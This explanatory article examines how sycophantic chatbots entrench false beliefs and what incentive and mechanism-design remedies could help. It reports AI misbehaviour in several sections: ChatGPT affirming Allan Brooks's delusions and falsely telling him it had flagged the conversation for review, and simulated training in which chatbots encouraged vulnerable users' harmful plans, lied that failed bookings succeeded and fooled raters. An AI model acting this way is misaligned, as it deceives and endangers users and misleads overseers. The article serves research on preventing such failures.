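# Incentive and mechanism-design fixes for chatbots that entrench false beliefs

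## How a chatbot's agreement can harden a false belief, and who could change the incentives

In AI research, sycophancy means a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate its user whether or not the user is right. Researchers have found it in many assistants built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The harm is often slight in a single exchange, but over weeks of conversation, steady agreement can help make a person nearly certain of something false. Since 2025, that risk has drawn lawsuits, letters from US state attorneys general and a fast-growing body of research. One group of proposed remedies would change incentives and rules, including what training rewards, how a chatbot responds when a user grows very sure, who checks the answers and what a company must disclose. Economists call the choice of such rules mechanism design.

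### The Allan Brooks case

One of the best-documented cases began in May 2025 and involved Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, read the full transcripts, more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. It also urged him to contact the National Security Agency. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness, spent some 300 hours in the conversation, and stopped believing these claims after about three weeks with help from another chatbot, Google's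 Gemini.

When Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who answered with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

Adler also ran the transcripts through classifiers, automatic labelling tools that OpenAI had released earlier that year. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its handling of distressed users. The transcripts show that ChatGPT's agreement and Brooks's delusion occurred together for weeks, but they don't show what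 he would have come to believe with a less agreeable chatbot, which is one reason researchers turned to models and experiments.

### What the terms mean, and how common spirals are

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only what they call inappropriate agreement, where the chatbot endorses a user's statement that it should have corrected or qualified. Theorists often measure the tendency by the sycophancy rate, the probability that the chatbot chooses a given reply to please the user rather than to inform them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite earlier measurements that put this rate at very roughly 50% to 70% across leading models.

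*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses the term "epistemic entrenchment" for the narrowing of a user's beliefs towards unwarranted certainty under sustained agreement. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which confidence in a false hypothesis keeps rising. Studies set different thresholds for counting spirals. Chandra and colleagues require 99% confidence within 100 rounds of conversation, while Beaumaster and Schrater require 90% within 50, so the spiral rates they report are not directly comparable.

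How often this happens to real people is unknown. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases, and that press accounts linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The paper's own study covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported harm, and finds markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot's messages. Because all 19 had reported harm, this figure gives no rate for ordinary users, and without a comparison group the study can't show that sycophancy was unusually high in their conversations.

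The closest thing to a population figure is OpenAI's estimate, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people a week. But the estimate includes people who were ill before they started using the app, so it is not a count of spirals. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, and its post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) leads with a claimed reduction of 65% to 80% in undesired responses. Adler has warned that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them.

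Journalists usually call the phenomenon "AI psychosis", but several researchers think this is a bad name. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that it covers too much. People apply it to a chatbot worsening an existing illness, to a chatbot supposedly causing a new one, and to someone falling in love with a chatbot. It also groups patients by what their belief is about, which can mislead treatment. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different care. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. Even "delusional" needs care, because psychiatrists use the word for a belief that resists contrary evidence, whereas the simulated users in the theoretical papers would change their minds if good evidence reached them.

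The dispute over the name also raises the question of what causes the harm, and the chatbot's agreement is only one candidate. Dohnány et al. (*Nature Mental Health*) describe a feedback loop between the chatbot's behaviour and the user's cognitive biases that deepens the user's sense of a relationship with the chatbot and increases social isolation. The chat logs are partly consistent with this account. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest and the chatbot's claims to be sentient appear much more often in longer conversations, but they could not tell whether these messages prolong conversations or result from their length. Removing sycophancy completely might therefore leave some of the harm in place.

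### How a taste for agreement gets into the reward

Much of the blame for sycophancy has fallen on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The method starts from a model that can already write fluent answers. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would pick and give each answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model is there to save money by standing in for human judges, who could not rate every answer during training.

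The reward model learns any bias in the raters' choices. In the common Bradley-Terry form, raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Suppose that raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise identical answers 55% of the time. The score gap that fits this is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, so agreement slightly raises an answer's score on every prompt, including prompts where the user is wrong. Training can then amplify this bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that if agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones, harder optimisation makes them more frequent. OpenAI gave a related explanation when it withdrew an "overly flattering or agreeable" update to its GPT-4o model, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (Georgetown Law, *Tech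 Brief*).

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a language model label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features to test which features predicted raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

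Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, examined the same question in three datasets in October 2026 and found a weaker preference for agreeable answers. They measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and ties were the most common outcome in all three. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Sharma and colleagues analysed HH-RLHF, the dataset with the widest gap, so their earlier result may partly reflect their choice of dataset.

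Still, the weaker finding doesn't rule out raters as a cause. On false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment favoured the less validating one by 2.3. The choice of raters and their instructions seems to matter a great deal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also worry that a dataset in which users are usually correct may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Some of the pressure to agree comes after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

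### How agreement moves a belief

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a rational person should revise a belief. In its odds form, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a user wonders whether a neighbour, who is in fact innocent, is a spy. The user starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. With the evidence strengths Chandra and colleagues chose for their simulation, an observation has a 3/5 chance of looking suspicious if the neighbour is a spy and a 2/5 chance if not. One suspicious observation therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, moving the user from 50% to 60%. Six in a row give odds of about 11.4 to 1, or 92%, and twelve give about 130 to 1, or over 99%. An innocent-looking observation divides the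 odds by 1.5. Since an innocent neighbour produces more of those, honest reporting pulls the user back towards the truth over time.

A sycophantic chatbot can lead a user to apply the wrong likelihood ratio. If the chatbot would have produced a suspicious-sounding detail whatever the neighbour was doing, the detail is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. A user who mistakenly assumes the chatbot is reporting honestly, and calculates correctly from that assumption, still multiplies the odds by 1.5. The user's next message then expresses more suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the cycle repeats. Chandra and colleagues found that even a simulated user who reasons perfectly can spiral this way.

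### Three games, and the rules someone could change

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. A chatbot's agreement is part of three such games.

In the game between trainer and model, the trainer sets the reward and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. The model is "self-interested" only in this sense. Two interventions change the reward. The first replaces raters' approval with another source of reward, such as peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict other answers. The second keeps the usual reward but subtracts a penalty when an answer endorses a user's false belief.

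Some fixes change the game between chatbot and user, which takes place in the conversation. Restricting the chatbot to true statements changes what it can say, and warning users about sycophancy changes how they interpret what it says. This group also includes friction, meaning resistance that takes the user effort to overcome, and rules about which answers a user checks. Another such fix is Belief Versioning, which saves healthy states of a user's estimated belief and restores one when a spiral appears. Labels and disclosed instructions belong here too, even when a law imposes them on the company, because they work by changing what the user knows.

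A company's relationships with its customers and regulator involve money and legal duties. Customers can reward or punish a chatbot's agreement by choosing among products. A regulator can demand audits and incident notices, or change how chatbot companies get paid.

Researchers disagree about which strategic interaction matters most. Beaumaster and Schrater argue that the central problem is the one between chatbot and user, more than the model's alignment. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), which tested how models respond to delusional beliefs after a long shared history, suggests that the trainer's role matters more. Some models used their relationship with the user to steer them back towards reality, and the study concludes that reinforcing delusions is "a preventable alignment failure". If some models can already do this, much must depend on how a company builds its model, though not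 every company necessarily has a reason to build it that way.

### The basic ideas of mechanism design

Cheap talk is a message that is free to send and that the receiver cannot verify, such as a used-car seller's assurance that the engine runs beautifully. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such talk can carry information when the two sides want similar things, and carries less as their interests diverge. Beaumaster and Schrater apply the idea to both a chatbot's replies and a user's messages. A reply chosen to please gives the user no information about the world. An opening line such as "I think my neighbor is watching me" gives the chatbot little information about why the user is asking. The user might be a growth-seeker, who wants to find out what is true, or a validation-seeker, who wants an existing belief confirmed.

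In what economists call a pooling equilibrium, different types of people behave alike and the outcome is stable. Nearly every job applicant writes "hard-working" in the cover letter, so the employer learns nothing from the phrase. In a separating equilibrium, the types behave differently enough for others to tell them apart. For example, an insurer can offer a cheap policy that leaves the driver to pay the first $1,000 of any claim, alongside a more expensive one that pays everything. Careful drivers tend to take the cheap policy because they expect few claims, so the insurer can learn from their choice what it couldn't learn by asking them. The case for friction rests on the same logic. If a challenge is harder on a validation-seeker than on a growth-seeker, their reactions should differ. But telling the two apart may be easier than the pooling account suggests, because a growth-seeker can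 easily type "argue against me", and a validation-seeker has little reason to copy that.

Rules are incentive compatible if each party does best by acting truthfully, or as the rules intend. Parents use such a rule when they let one child cut the cake and the other pick first, because the cutter then does best by cutting evenly. Rewarding a chatbot for raters' approval is not incentive compatible when raters prefer a pleasing falsehood to a correction.

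The participation constraint requires that each party prefer taking part to leaving. An evening-class teacher who corrects every mistake may teach well, but the corrections don't help students who quit for an easier class. A chatbot's user can close the window or switch to a rival product, so any remedy that makes conversation less pleasant has to account for the risk that users will leave. The freedom to leave can also help people escape a false belief, as it did when Brooks took his theory to Gemini.

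## Two fixes tested on an ideal reasoner: only true statements, and informed users

Two of the simplest remedies for sycophancy would leave conversations about as pleasant as before. A developer could stop a chatbot from making things up, and a company, journalist or government could tell users that chatbots agree too readily. In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues tested both remedies on a simulated user who reasons without error. Real people reason less well, so a fix that fails to protect this user probably won't protect them either.

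### The simulated conversation

The user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she starts out undecided. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, which the simulation picks at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance that she says so and a 40% chance that she says they are safe.
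2. The bot draws two data points, which are like the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of favouring the truth and a 2/5 chance of favouring the falsehood. The bot doesn't know which answer is true.
3. The bot picks a reply. With a probability equal to the sycophancy rate, it picks whatever reply will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it is impartial, choosing one of the two data points at random and reporting it correctly.
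4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, given what she assumes about how the bot picks its replies.

Suppose a bot can mention either of two headlines. One reports a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other reports a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has just said that vaccines worry her, an impartial bot is equally likely to mention either. A sycophantic bot mentions the allergic reaction or falsely claims that the study found a link. It is not trying to convince her of anything, so any certainty she reaches results from their exchange.

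Chandra and colleagues varied the sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in a false belief. A "naive" user assumes every reply is impartial, while an "informed" user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. They paired each kind of user with a bot that could invent evidence and with a "factual" bot that could report only true data points.

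| Bot | User | How often users spiralled, compared with an impartial bot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can invent evidence | Naive | Significantly more often at every sycophancy rate from 10% up, reaching half of all conversations at 100% |
| True statements only | Naive | Less often than with the inventing bot, but still significantly more from 10% up |
| Can invent evidence | Informed | Far less often than naive users; significantly above the impartial bot from 10% to 50%, then declining from 60% |
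| True statements only | Informed | Less often than naive users; significantly above the impartial bot from 20% up, and more often than with the inventing bot |

Chandra and colleagues chose arbitrary parameter values that they considered plausible. They report that a stronger initial belief in the truth, or a stricter threshold, lowers all the spiral rates without changing the pattern.

Chat logs give some support to the loop at the centre of the simulation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits statistical models to the logs that Moore and colleagues described, in which chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A model in which user and chatbot each influence the other's delusional messages fitted far better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The better fit means that the chatbot's endorsements help predict the user's,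 but it doesn't show that users update their beliefs as the simulation assumes.

### Why the naive user spirals

As in the example of the neighbour, each reply multiplies or divides the naive user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5, so she becomes 99% confident in it once the replies supporting it outnumber those against it by about twelve. An impartial bot supports the falsehood in two out of five replies on average. The chance that the supporting replies ever lead by twelve is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, and it is slightly lower within 100 rounds.

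When the bot is always sycophantic and free to make things up, the user's first opinion is effectively random, with even odds of being true or false. If she first says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot's support makes her more likely to say so again, and her confidence in the falsehood tends to grow. The same process moves her towards the truth if she first says that vaccines are safe, but for equally bad reasons. No information from the world reaches her, so half the users end up sure of the falsehood.

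Invented evidence would do some of this damage even without sycophancy. For comparison, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that makes up replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion. When all its replies are random, they amount to tosses of a fair coin, and about 23% of naive users would drift past the threshold within 100 rounds. The sycophantic bot's figure is higher, at 50%, because each reply affects what the user says next. With naive users, the sycophantic bot caused more spirals than the random one at every sycophancy rate above zero.

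### What a rule against false statements achieves

A factual bot still chooses which of two true data points to mention. Chandra and colleagues compare this bot to a chatbot that looks up documents and cites its sources but is trained with rewards for engagement and approval.

Suppose a factual bot is always sycophantic, and let p be the user's belief in the false hypothesis. She voices the falsehood with probability p. The bot can then support her unless both data points favour the truth, which happens with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36, so it supports her 64% of the time. She voices the truth with probability 1 − p, and the reply then favours the falsehood only if both data points do, which has probability 2/5 × 2/5 = 0.16. The overall probability that a reply favours the falsehood is therefore 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p.

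For an undecided user this is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot. The factual sycophant therefore doesn't initially push her towards the falsehood, but it amplifies any lean she develops by chance. Once p passes about 71%, more than half the replies favour the falsehood and her belief tends to drift away from the truth. If she leans towards the truth, the bot helps her reach it faster, and the share of replies favouring the falsehood falls to 16% as p approaches zero.

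The model's rules are simple enough to calculate how much limiting the bot to true statements helps. With an always-sycophantic bot, the naive user's chance of spiralling falls from 50% to about 15%. At a sycophancy rate of 60%, within the range that earlier studies measured in real chatbots, it falls from about 36% to about 8%, even if the conversation never ends. Below a rate of about 42%, a factual bot moves her towards the truth on average, whatever she believes, so she spirals only after a run of bad luck, which sycophancy makes more likely.

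These figures assume an undecided user, but many people come to a chatbot because they already suspect something. A user who starts out 77% confident in the falsehood is past the tipping point, and a factual bot that is always sycophantic would eventually bring her to 99% about 57% of the time, compared with under 3% for an impartial bot. A rule against false statements therefore protects people least when they arrive with a strong suspicion.

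The tipping point also depends on assuming that the user voices opinions in proportion to her belief. If she always voiced the answer she thought more likely, she would start to drift away from the truth as soon as her belief in the false answer passed 50%.

### Why an informed user can still be misled

The informed user starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After each reply, she revises her estimate of that rate and her belief about vaccines. She gives agreement less weight because a sycophantic bot would have agreed anyway. If she knew that an inventing bot was sycophantic half the time, a supportive reply would multiply her odds by only 1.14. A contradicting reply would still divide them by the full 1.5, because only impartial replies ever contradict the user in this model.

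Such a user still spirals sometimes, and Chandra and colleagues explain this by analogy with a result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor can choose which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must report the full results honestly.

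Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminating reports concern innocent people, but she convicts all 60 because at even odds she has no reason to prefer acquittal. A fully revealing investigation would have produced 30 convictions, so the prosecutor's choice of investigation doubles the conviction rate, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing and makes no error.

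The rules of probability require only that the judge's beliefs average out, across cases, to her starting belief. Here she ends up at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the rest, for an average of 30%. A persuader can therefore do harm even when the listener knows the strategy. The analogy to the sycophantic bot is loose, because the prosecutor always wants the same verdict and commits to an investigation in advance, whereas the bot supports whatever the user has just said.

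The simulated user also has trouble telling flattery from confirmation. When she keeps voicing the same opinion, an impartial bot agrees with her 60% of the time if the opinion is true, and an inventing bot with a sycophancy rate of one third agrees just as often if it is false. She could tell the two cases apart only by voicing the opposite opinion and seeing how the bot reacts, which she does less often as she grows more certain.

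A rule against false statements can make sycophancy even harder for an informed user to detect. An inventing bot that is always sycophantic agrees with the user 100% of the time, which soon looks suspicious. A factual bot that is always sycophantic agrees with a false opinion only 64% of the time, because on some days it has no supporting fact to offer. That is close to the 60% agreement the user would get from an impartial bot if her opinion were true. This is probably why informed users spiralled more often with the factual bot than with the inventing one. Chandra and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that sycophancy leaves weaker statistical evidence in true statements.

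### How much awareness helps an ideal reasoner

An informed user's risk of spiralling is small, and a standard result in probability puts an upper limit on it. The paper's title, which says that sycophantic chatbots cause spirals "even in ideal Bayesians", could wrongly suggest that awareness is a weak defence.

When a user hears only impartial replies, each reply raises her odds on the falsehood by a factor of 1.5 with probability 2/5 and lowers them by the same factor with probability 3/5. Her new odds average 2/5 × 1.5 + 3/5 × 1/1.5 = 1 times her old odds. Mathematicians call a quantity that stays level on average a martingale; the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot borrow has at most one chance in 99 of ever holding $99, because anything better would make the game favourable. This limit is known as Ville's inequality. *Bayesian Inference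 Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) applies it to experiments in which analysts check the results after every observation, and the limit holds no matter when they stop.

A user who is unsure of the sycophancy rate gets the same protection only on average over the rates she considers possible, and only if her model of the bot is right. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives this version of the result for trials with an unknown parameter. The informed user starts at odds of 1 to 1 and counts as spiralling when her odds reach 99 to 1, so her chance of ever spiralling, averaged over those rates, is at most 1/99, or about 1%, however long she talks. This limit applies to both the inventing bot and the factual bot.

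The published simulations are consistent with this. Chandra and colleagues write that, in some cases, the fixes leave spiralling only slightly more common than with the impartial bot, and they plot the informed users' results on a different scale from the naive users'. With the inventing bot, the increase appears at sycophancy rates of 10% to 50% and shrinks at higher ones. The risk can exceed 1% at some rates if it is lower at others, but it can't exceed 1% by much over a wide range. A 2% risk at every rate from 0 to 50% would use up the entire allowance. The increases are statistically significant, which with 10,000 conversations per setting requires a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point.

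The limit also shows how far the prosecutor analogy goes. The judge convicts when she is at least 50% sure of guilt, which lets the prosecutor convict three in seven innocent defendants. If the judge began undecided and convicted only at 99%, the prosecutor's best possible investigation would convict one in 99 innocent defendants. An informed user who acts with less certainty has less protection, and at the 90% threshold that Beaumaster and Schrater use, the limit rises to one in nine.

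Most of the spiralling in the paper therefore comes from the naive user's mistaken belief that the bot is impartial. When the bot invents evidence and always agrees, half of naive users become 99% sure of the falsehood. An informed user who hears nothing but agreement never becomes more than 60% sure, because each further agreement also strengthens her suspicion that the bot agrees with everything.

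Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That is fair as a general point about risk, but the model can't be used to estimate the real percentage. In the same simulations, even an impartial bot misleads nearly 0.8% of naive users, which would be almost eight million people in a billion. The comparisons between settings are more informative than the absolute rates.

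The 1% limit holds only if the user starts out treating the bot's actual behaviour as a serious possibility. For someone who has heard of sycophancy but gives the bot's true sycophancy rate a prior probability of only 2%, the limit is about 50%, which is hardly any protection. A one-line notice may not change real users' assumptions enough to help.

Some people also recognise sycophancy and carry on. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Both Torres and Allan Brooks eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but both continued to spiral. In studies of people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy, some became more sceptical, but others accepted it as valid or even welcomed it. An ideal reasoner would have discounted the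 praise. If warnings fail in experiments with real people (covered with the disclosure rules), the most likely reason is that people don't apply what they know, which a model of perfect reasoning does little to explain.

### Selective evidence tested on people

The simulations predict that true but selected evidence can make people more confident without making them better informed. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with 557 online participants in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They model sycophancy as biased sampling, in which the chatbot generates examples from the user's hypothesis instead of from the world. They prove that such examples leave the average belief across many rational users unchanged. But each user grows more confident in whichever hypothesis they happened to favour. With two equally plausible hypotheses, half of these users would end up certain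 of the wrong one.

The experiment adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". Participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and then received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. Each participant made three guesses, and the median participant took about five minutes.

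The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the real rule, so neither chatbot gives a false example.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first guess to third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
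| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one told to confirm. Its users found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and they finished slightly more confident than they had started. For another group, the chatbot was told to praise participants enthusiastically but not which sequences to show, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. Praise therefore didn't lower the discovery rate below the ordinary chatbot's, which suggests that the choice of evidence did more harm here than flattery.

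The results for confidence are stronger than those for discovery. Among participants who never found the rule, those who saw confirming sequences gained 10.5 points of confidence and those who saw contradicting ones lost 15.8. But the difference in their discovery rates, 8.4% against 14.1%, was not statistically significant. Random sequences had a much clearer advantage in discovery. Dropout may have affected the confidence figures, because 16.1% of participants in the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Participants could also change their guess between rounds, so a drop in confidence may reflect doubt about a new guess rather than the old one.

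The experiment used a low-stakes number puzzle, and Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that political or personal beliefs may behave differently. They expect such beliefs to be harder to change, but think the effect could also be stronger there, because developers train chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence on those subjects. No group received false examples or a warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much either fix would help people.

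The puzzle experiment suggests a stricter version of the factual-only rule, under which a chatbot's evidence would have to be representative as well as true. Random sequences met that standard, and so does the impartial bot in the simulations of Chandra and colleagues. The standard would be hard to enforce, because an auditor can check a single statement against a source but must know what the chatbot left out to judge whether its selection is fair. That was easy in the experiment because the experimenters had written the puzzle's rule and could list sequences that obeyed it, but no such list exists for questions about a user's health, marriage or suspicious neighbour.

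## Changing where the training reward comes from

An auditor rarely knows enough to judge whether a chatbot's evidence is representative, but a developer can act earlier by changing what training rewards. In ordinary RLHF, the reward approximates people's immediate approval, so a reply that selects pleasing evidence can score well. Training with a reward from another source might not produce such replies. In April 2025, OpenAI instead gave its users' approval more influence over training.

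### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

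A moderate change in how much user ratings count can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, for illustration, that a correction scores one point higher than an agreeable falsehood on the primary signal but two points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the ratings count 30% as much as the primary signal, the correction still scores 0.4 points higher overall, but if they count 60% as much, the falsehood scores 0.2 points higher.

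OpenAI's checks before release gave little warning. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results, and those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong call. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the update, so a bias in those ratings would have looked like success.

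The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI also said it would change its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Withdrawing the update did not end the problem, since Allan Brooks's conversation began in May, after the earlier version had returned.

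### How training can single out the users it can win over

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can lead to much worse habits than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained chatbot, and repeated the process.

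Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or commit violence, and the chatbot learned to provide it. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

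Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice and left a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the background information didn't describe these users as gullible.

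This small group matters because pleasing gameable users slightly raises the reward, and nothing in the reward offsets that gain. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and good advice pleases all the resilient users but none of the gameable ones. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice then pleases 98% of users. One that identifies the gameable users and tells them what they want to hear, while giving everyone else good advice, pleases 100%.

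Standard safeguards worked poorly. The researchers added conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the training material, but this barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even though it improved the model's scores on published safety tests. Using a second model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Published tests for sycophancy often showed no change even in the most harmful models, and they showed none when only 2% of users were gameable.

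The users in these experiments were language models following prompts, and the chatbots were small ones from 2024, so the results can't be used to estimate how many real people a commercial chatbot could win over in this way. They do show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify such people when they exist. A user in a delusional spiral, who rewards confirmation and resents doubt, fits the description well but would barely affect a company's average satisfaction score.

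### Raters who did not write the prompt

Williams and colleagues argue that paid outside raters are harder to game than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply. It can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's messages reveal what that user would like to hear.

Shared beliefs are another reason to have different people write the prompts and rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic rewards and models when the same person does both. Raters may favour an agreeing answer because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same belief. Someone who has just told a chatbot that vaccines are dangerous probably believes it, whereas a stranger rating the answer may not.

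Suppose raters who share the user's false belief pick the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and other raters pick it 30% of the time.

- If users rate their own conversations, the agreeing answer wins 90% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula its score is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, above the correction's.
- If strangers do the rating and one in five shares the belief, the agreeing answer wins 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of comparisons, and its score is about 0.3 below the correction's.
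- If 60% of the strangers share the belief, the agreeing answer wins 66% of comparisons and scores about 0.7 above the correction.

With these invented figures, independent rating reverses the bias as long as fewer than a third of the strangers share the error. It should therefore help most with private delusions, such as a user's belief that they have broken the internet's security, and least with popular misconceptions. It would do little about raters who choose the agreeing reply out of kindness. If most people who reject a belief still preferred the reply that agreed with it, changing the raters would not remove the bias.

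Shapira and colleagues offer the idea as a conjecture but don't test it. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with it, since a thumbs-up comes from the person who wrote the prompt, but OpenAI changed several things at once. A cleaner test would have users and strangers rate the same pairs of answers.

Outside raters also cost money, while companies get thumbs-up data for free, and a stranger who reads part of a long conversation may not know whether the user's account of events is true. Models can fool paid raters too. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which RLHF taught models to convince human raters that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

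### Ratings that come after the consequences

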